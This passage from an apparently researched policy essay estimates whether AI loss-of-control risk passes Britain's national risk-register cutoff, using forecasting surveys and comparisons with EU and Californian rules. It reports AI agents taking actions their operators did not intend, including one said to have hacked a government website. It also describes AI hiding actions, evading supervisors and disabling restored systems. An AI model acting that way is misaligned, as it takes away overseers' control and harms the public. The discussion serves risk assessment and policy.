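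A survey at Harvard University shows how strong self-selection can be. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people before and after a talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, using a version of the 2023 extinction question. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median answer before the talk was between 40 and 60 per cent, whereas the median among AI researchers had been 5 per cent. After the talk, the Harvard median rose to between 60 and 80 per cent. Of the ten self-described experts in the audience, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

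Differences in the question's wording and format may explain part of the gap. Kestin and Soares told respondents to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", and offered ranges where the original survey asked for a number. They also pointed out that AI researchers' estimates could instead be biased downwards, since people who thought the work very dangerous might not choose it as a career. Selection can therefore bias a survey in either direction, and a low response rate alone does not show which.

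Wording can mislead researchers as well as respondents. In its first report, the Forecasting Research Institute misdescribed the answers to a question about future AI progress, which asked members of its standing panel to predict what the panel itself would later judge to have happened. The institute revised the report after a reader pointed out the error, according to the online discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that asking the same people repeatedly, as the institute now does, may help separate real changes of mind from noise.

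Agreement between forecasters is weak evidence if they all rely on the same sources. Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 AI language models. Their median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. 88 per cent of answers gave loss of control as the most likely cause. Surveys, experts or forecasters were mentioned in 18 per cent of the explanations, and Kauk concluded that the models were probably repeating what people had written. Human experts who have read the same few surveys may also be repeating what others have written.

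### The forecasters' track record

Meteorologists learn from thousands of forecasts that soon prove right or wrong. Nobody gets that kind of practice with human extinction. Suppose somebody is evenly divided between two theories, one that gives extinction a 10 per cent chance within a decade and one that gives it 0.1 per cent. Ten safe years are likely under both, so they should reduce confidence in the more pessimistic theory only from 50 to about 47 per cent:

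0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.999) ≈ 0.47

Forecasters have a track record on AI progress, and most of them underestimated it. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened by October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were the only group that mostly overestimated it, and they did so only slightly. In December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median forecast of around 2054 for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of those in September 2026.

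The 2022 tournament has a similar record. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given only a 2.3 per cent chance of this happening so early, and experts 8.6 per cent. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the outcomes that occurred an average chance of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent.

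Experts and superforecasters have since raised their forecasts of AI's effect on society by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Over nine months, superforecasters, whose forecasts had lagged the most, raised theirs about twice as much as experts did.

Faster progress is a reason to raise estimates of harm, and the panel's two scenarios give a rough idea of how much. Suppose a panellist accepted the experts' figures for 2100, gave rapid progress a 20 per cent chance and treated slow progress as the only alternative. The panellist's overall chance of an AI catastrophe would be:

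0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%

If the panellist raised the chance of rapid progress to 60 per cent because of the record, the result would be 6.8 per cent. That is nearly double, but the change is small compared with the differences between forecasters. Most of those differences must come from disagreement about what powerful AI systems would do and whether people could stop them, and results in mathematics do not settle those questions.

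Forecasts of rapid improvement in AI have also held up better than forecasts of large economic effects. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, the writer Richard Hanania accepted that people who predicted rapid improvement had been right, but asked where the promised growth and job losses were. Todd found that most forecasters had correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. Catastrophe from loss of control requires more than economic change does, since an AI system would have to act against people's wishes, get past their defences and keep them from recovering. Still, the lack of large effects so far is limited reassurance about systems much more capable than today's.

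The superforecasters underestimated AI progress, but that alone does not justify dismissing their low estimates of extinction risk. Across all 38 resolved questions, they and the experts were about equally accurate, and both groups expected too much from green technology. Participants who did well on the short-term questions were no more likely to give high estimates of long-term risk than those who did badly. The tournament's results so far therefore give little reason to prefer the experts' estimate of 3 per cent to the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent.

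## How the forecasts compare with the cutoffs

Most published forecasts of an AI catastrophe are above one chance in 100,000 a year, including some from people who think one is very unlikely. If British officials had relied on these forecasts, the 2019 cutoff would not have kept the risk out of the national assessment. The government has nevertheless classed AI as a chronic risk, and low probability is not among its published reasons.

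### Annual equivalents

To compare a forecast for several decades with an annual cutoff, assume a constant risk and work backwards from the total. If P is the chance over n years, the annual chance p is:

p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

In 2022, superforecasters gave a 0.38 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Over 78 years, that is an annual chance of about 1 in 20,000, or five times the cutoff. The table shows other forecasts converted in the same way. The 2023 survey of AI researchers and Yann LeCun's estimate had no deadline, so their annual figures are based on an assumed period of a century.

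| Forecast | Stated chance | Annual chance, if constant | Multiple of the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian experts: loss of control with more than nine deaths or $20 million in cost | 10–20% in five years | 1 in 48 to 1 in 23 | 2,100–4,400 |
| 2026 panel's experts: AI kills over 10% of people, rapid progress | 10% by 2100 | 1 in 700 | 140 |
| AI researchers: extinction or permanent disempowerment | 5%, assumed per century | 1 in 1,950 | 51 |
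| Tournament's AI experts: extinction | 3% by 2100 | 1 in 2,600 | 39 |
| 2026 panel's experts: AI kills over 10% of people, slow progress | 2% by 2100 | 1 in 3,700 | 27 |
| Superforecasters: extinction | 0.38% by 2100 | 1 in 20,000 | 5 |
| "Skeptical" forecasters: existential catastrophe | 0.12% by 2100 | 1 in 65,000 | 1.5 |
| LeCun: existential risk | under 0.01%, assumed per century | under 1 in 1 million | under 0.1 |

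Even the "skeptical" group's estimate is slightly above the cutoff. Only LeCun's is below it.

The assumption that the forecasts cover a century matters more for LeCun's estimate than for the AI researchers' estimate. The researchers' 5 per cent would fall below the cutoff only if it covered more than about 5,100 years, while LeCun's 0.01 per cent would reach the cutoff if all the risk fell within ten years.

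The risk could pass the cutoff and still score low on the likelihood scale. Over five years, the superforecasters' figure comes to about 0.02 per cent, which scores 1 out of 5, and the researchers' to about 0.26 per cent, which scores 2. The Australian figure falls in the 5 to 25 per cent band and scores 4, but it is for a much milder event. A risk with a low likelihood score can still be included in a register. The UK government describes a national power outage, one of the most significant risks in the 2026 register, as "low likelihood but catastrophic".

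### What the conversion leaves out

All of these forecasts except the Australian one also include deliberate misuse of AI. If loss of control accounted for only a fifth of the superforecasters' figure, its annual chance would be about 1 in 100,000, right at the cutoff. But officials would also have to count a loss of control that killed thousands of people in Britain without causing extinction, which forecasts of extinction leave out.

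The Australian forecast has the opposite problem, because most of the events it covers might be small. Suppose that its lower figure, 10 per cent over five years, is correct, and that only one such event in 1,000 becomes a catastrophe. The annual chance of a catastrophe is then:

10% × 1/1,000 ÷ 5 = 1/50,000

This is still twice the cutoff. The catastrophic version would fall below the cutoff only if the proportion were under about 1 in 2,000.

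British officials assess harm to Britain, while most of the forecasters considered the whole world. This makes no difference for extinction. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity might not reach Britain, but if the chance that it would were at least 1 in 20, the panel's lowest long-term estimate would still meet the cutoff. The difference matters most for the smaller incidents in the Australian study, which concerned harm in Australia.

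Timing is a more serious difficulty, because the 2019 rule covered only the next year. The superforecasters' 0.38 per cent meets the cutoff only if at least 0.26 per cent of all the risk up to 2100 falls in the coming year, about a fifth of what that year would have if the risk were spread evenly. An official who thought that dangerous systems were decades away could reasonably put the share lower. In January 2026 the House of Lords Library told peers that experts agreed AI systems could not yet undermine human control, although some systems had begun to show rudimentary versions of the abilities required. But if the whole 0.38 per cent fell within one decade, the annual chance in that decade would average about 1 in 2,600.

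Forecasts with an early deadline avoid much of this problem. Experts on the 2026 panel gave a 0.08 per cent chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2030, even if progress was slow. That is roughly 1 in 5,000 a year, about twenty times the cutoff.

Some surveys are also too coarse to measure such small chances. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years, assuming no further precautions. Each of those estimates is over 2,000 times the cutoff. But the survey used a 100-point scale, on which a single point for catastrophe means a chance of about 1 in 500 a year. An expert who believed the true figure was 1 in 50,000 would have had to enter a fraction of a point, round down to zero or overstate the risk a hundredfold. The surveys that asked for a percentage directly, including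 the tournament, are better evidence of whether the risk is above or below the cutoff.

### How confident an assessor must be

An official might find the forecasts unconvincing and want to exclude the risk anyway. To do so consistently, the official must be very sure that they are wrong. Suppose the official considers two views, one that the chance is 5 per cent a century and the other that it is zero. If w is the weight on the first view, the overall annual chance reaches the cutoff when:

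w × 1/1,950 = 1/100,000, so w ≈ 2%

An official who gives more than about 2 per cent weight to the higher estimate should therefore keep the risk in the assessment. If the lower estimate is LeCun's, spread over a century, rather than zero, the threshold falls slightly, to 1.8 per cent.

How confident the official must be depends on which forecast they are rejecting. The threshold is about 20 per cent for the superforecasters' forecast of 0.38 per cent by 2100, so an official who was 85 per cent sure that the true chance was zero could exclude the risk. The threshold falls to about 2.6 per cent for the forecast of 3 per cent by the tournament's AI experts.

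The weight given to an estimate should reflect the reasons behind it. Someone will give almost any disaster a 5 per cent chance, and officials would fill the register if they gave every such estimate 2 per cent weight. A prediction of the end of the world based on a dream deserves far less, because the dream has no connection with the event. AI researchers have at least studied the technology, and the figure of 5 per cent is the median of 1,321 answers. They have no record of predicting extinction, and people who answer such surveys may be unusually worried, but these faults would have to have inflated the estimate about fiftyfold for the corrected figure to fall below the cutoff.

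The argument also differs from Pascal's mugging. The risk passes the cutoff on probability alone, so the official doesn't multiply by the number of deaths, and a doubt of a few per cent is ordinary.

### Where Britain has placed the risk

In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next National Risk Register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, replied that the 2025 register referred to AI as a chronic risk, that the *Chronic Risks Analysis* covered it, and that the science department's own AI risk register included loss-of-control scenarios (Jarvis 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). He did not say whether the next National Risk Register would include them, and he gave no likelihood for any of them.

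The AI entry in the *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers biased decisions, fraud, disinformation, job losses, cyber attacks, the design of biological weapons and an arms race between countries. It warns that AI could outpace safety measures but does not describe a system that escapes human control, so the document is an odd reference for questions about loss of control. The UK government plans a new edition before the end of this Parliament.

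The next register came out five months after Jarvis's answer. The government's guide to it again classed the evolving impact of AI as a chronic risk. The guide does not list all 95 of the register's entries, but loss of control is not among the most significant risks it names. None of the new entries that officials named when they announced the register concerns loss of control either. The officials treated AI mainly as something that makes other emergencies worse, for example by automating cyber attacks. The classified assessment could differ, since the government leaves some highly sensitive subjects out of the public version.

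A progress report on resilience, which the Cabinet Office published with the register, put AI under "longer term challenges" and mentioned jobs, social trust, cyber attacks and faked videos. The only reason these documents give that concerns probability is the general argument that chronic risks do not suit probabilistic assessment. This argument is about what kind of problem AI is, and it would apply equally to a chronic risk that was certain to happen.

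The Cabinet Office has not published a reason for leaving a sudden loss of control out of the acute risks. Officials may have applied a cutoff privately, judged the evidence too thin, or thought existing entries covered the consequences. Disagreement among experts might also have discouraged them from choosing a figure. Rough (2026) told MPs in the briefing *AI safety* that researchers dispute both what the risks from AI are and how likely they are.

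Ministers have meanwhile become much more worried. In March 2026 Kanishka Narayan, now the AI minister, said in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), that the government was preparing for "the possibility of very rapid progress". In September he told Parliament, in *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), that OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's AI Security Institute had reported cases of AI agents taking consequential actions that their operators did not intend. The operators had set each agent a task and left it to work for hours or days with little or no supervision.

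On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, read MPs part of a letter from the institute. According to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, the institute's scientists believe that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they "remain highly uncertain". Burnham announced a new Cabinet committee on AI. Associated Press (2026) reported that he would make control of AI the main goal of Britain's year leading the G20, the group of the world's largest economies.

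Neither the passage that Burnham read nor the government's 2023 paper on frontier AI gives a probability to compare with the cutoff of one in 100,000. But a government that sets up a Cabinet committee on a danger does not regard it as negligible, so it is hard to see how that danger could fall below the cutoff.

### Gradual and sudden loss of control

The case for treating loss of control as a chronic risk is strongest when it happens gradually. The House of Lords Library's briefing describes a passive form, in which people stop supervising AI systems properly because the systems are too fast or complex, because people trust them too much, or because competitors are automating too. Nobody could identify the day control was lost, and emergency services or an emergency committee could do little about it.

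In the active form, AI systems undermine human control, for example by hiding their actions or evading the people who supervise them. Such behavior could begin on a particular day and require a response within hours. An AI agent spreading through hospital computers would fit the government's definition of an acute risk about as well as a cyber attack does.

The most extreme case fits less well, because an acute risk must be time-bound and a permanent loss of control has no end. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) separates a "deviation", which causes too little harm to matter nationally, from "bounded" loss of control, which does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, and "strict" loss of control, which is permanent. A bounded incident is the natural choice for an emergency register, because planners could decide who would disconnect the affected systems, how hospitals would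 work without them and how officials would tell whether the agent had gone. They could do much less about strict loss of control once it had happened, though the risk of it would strengthen the case for prevention.

Some of that planning has started outside the register. The government commissioned a RAND report on preparing for loss-of-control incidents. The report recommended a shared definition, criteria for detecting an incident, procedures for escalating it and measures for containing it. In October 2026 Narayan announced further work on serious incidents involving autonomous agents. According to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*, he thought a breach of Britain's cyber defences "likely, if not inevitable" and pointed to an OpenAI agent that had hacked an Australian government website.

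Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, complained in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* that the announcement set no timetable and gave regulators no new powers, and that even a duty to report incidents was only under consideration. A register entry would not have given regulators those powers either, but it would have required a department to take responsibility for the risk, describe a scenario and submit its estimates to outside experts.

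The register already has entries for cyber attacks and for the failure of digital systems. Officials could reasonably argue that these cover a small incident, because the damage would look similar, but the argument is weaker for a large one. After an ordinary failure, engineers can restore a system from a backup and expect it to keep working. If an agent still had access, it might disable the restored system too, and copies of it might be running in countries where British officials had no authority.

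The government could list the chronic and acute risks of AI separately, as it does with antimicrobial resistance and pandemics. It could keep AI's gradual effects in the *Chronic Risks Analysis* and add one bounded loss-of-control scenario to the register. Officials could base that scenario on the summer's incidents, although none caused harm on a national scale.

### Australia, Europe and California

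Australia has no national risk assessment that could include the risk. According to the Australian survey team's article in The Strategist, medical and aviation regulators could handle AI in their own fields, but nobody was responsible for the dangers of general-purpose systems. Depending on the threat, between 78 and 93 per cent of the experts called the government's measures inadequate. The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, had asked it to pause new rules for high-risk AI until officials had worked out which dangers existing regulators could not cover. Such an analysis can identify a danger that has no regulator, but it does not show how that danger compares with floods or pandemics.

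The European Union has a code of practice for general-purpose AI that helps developers comply with its AI Act. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), the code lists four systemic risks: loss of control, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. A developer that follows the code must assess loss of control whatever probability it would assign, so the risk does not have to pass a probability cutoff to be included. However, companies assess their own models, and the code does not oblige any government to prepare for an incident.

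As Ziosi and colleagues explain, the code lets developers state the result as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution, and its examples include both percentage ranges and a verbal rating such as "unlikely" with "high" impact. Two companies could therefore write "unlikely" about risks whose probabilities differ a thousandfold. The code does require a safety margin to allow for errors in testing, later improvements in a model, and safeguards that people or the model might get around.

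California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, sets a numerical threshold for severity but describes likelihood only in words. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incidents it covers include a model evading the control of its developer or user. A developer that believed LeCun might argue that the risk was not material, while one that accepted the survey of AI researchers could hardly do so. The American environmental rule of 1986 made that argument harder, because it expressly included low-probability catastrophes.

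According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), both the European code and the Californian law leave the method of assessment largely undefined. The code calls for "state of the art" modelling, but specialists disagree about what that is.

### Capability thresholds and numerical limits

AI developers mostly use *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which a model requires stronger precautions, to decide when to add safeguards. For example, a company might require them once a model can carry out a long cyber attack without human help. Developers can test for an ability before they release a model, but no test can directly measure a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe.

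The drawback, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, is that capability thresholds mainly show that a harm is possible and often neglect the circumstances that make it likely. The same model could be fairly safe on an isolated computer and dangerous with access to a power company's controls. Setting a capability threshold also involves an unstated judgement about acceptable risk, because somebody has to decide that models below it are safe enough.

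At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. They could define these thresholds by a model's abilities, by estimated risk or in other ways. Raman and colleagues report that Leonie Koessler and co-authors argued that year for defining them mainly by likelihood and impact. That would bring AI closer to aviation and nuclear power, where regulators limit the probability of a given harm. Britain has no such limit for AI. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* listed ten gaps in British regulation and put the need to "define the harms and acceptable risks" first.

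The limits for nuclear sites give an idea of how strict a numerical rule might be. The superforecasters' estimate is equivalent to an annual risk of 1 in 20,000 to each person. That is half the British nuclear regulator's upper figure of 1 in 10,000 and about fifty times its lower figure of 1 in a million. The estimate from the tournament's AI experts is nearly four times the upper figure. A regulator would probably want a much lower limit for an event that could kill everybody.

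Raman and colleagues object that the estimated ranges may be too wide to show clearly whether a risk is above or below a numerical limit. If the evidence about a model is consistent with a yearly risk anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million, a limit of 1 in a million will not settle whether the developer may release it. Ziosi and colleagues add that a single number may not show that the harm could happen in several different ways.

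Jackson and colleagues explain why engineers' methods for reactors do not transfer easily to general-purpose AI. A fault tree assumes that analysts can list most of the ways a system might fail. General-purpose AI works in open-ended settings, its reasoning is hard to inspect, and it can fail in ways that hide the error. They describe two approaches that analysts can take instead. One is to write detailed scenarios and estimate the probability of each step. The other is to build a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of how one event changes the probability of the next, and update it with evidence from tests and incidents. Neither method yet gives figures reliable enough to distinguish a probability of 1 in 50,000 from one of 1 in 200,000.

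These objections are stronger against making a number the only condition for release than against estimating one at all. A regulator could put the burden of proof on the developer, as nuclear regulators do, and refuse permission if the upper end of the estimated range was too high. This demanding standard might stop useful models whose actual risk was negligible.

An absolute limit would also correct a weakness in how companies now judge risk. Many assess how much risk a new model adds to a baseline, such as their previous model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can then grow without anyone noticing. If each new model were 10 per cent riskier than the last, every release might look acceptable, but after twenty releases the risk would be almost seven times as high. A limit on each company's total would not be enough, because ten companies that each stayed just under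 1 in a million a year would together expose the public to a risk of about 1 in 100,000 a year. Somebody would have to set a limit for the whole industry and divide it among the companies, much as aviation regulators divided the acceptable risk of a crash among an airliner's possible failures.
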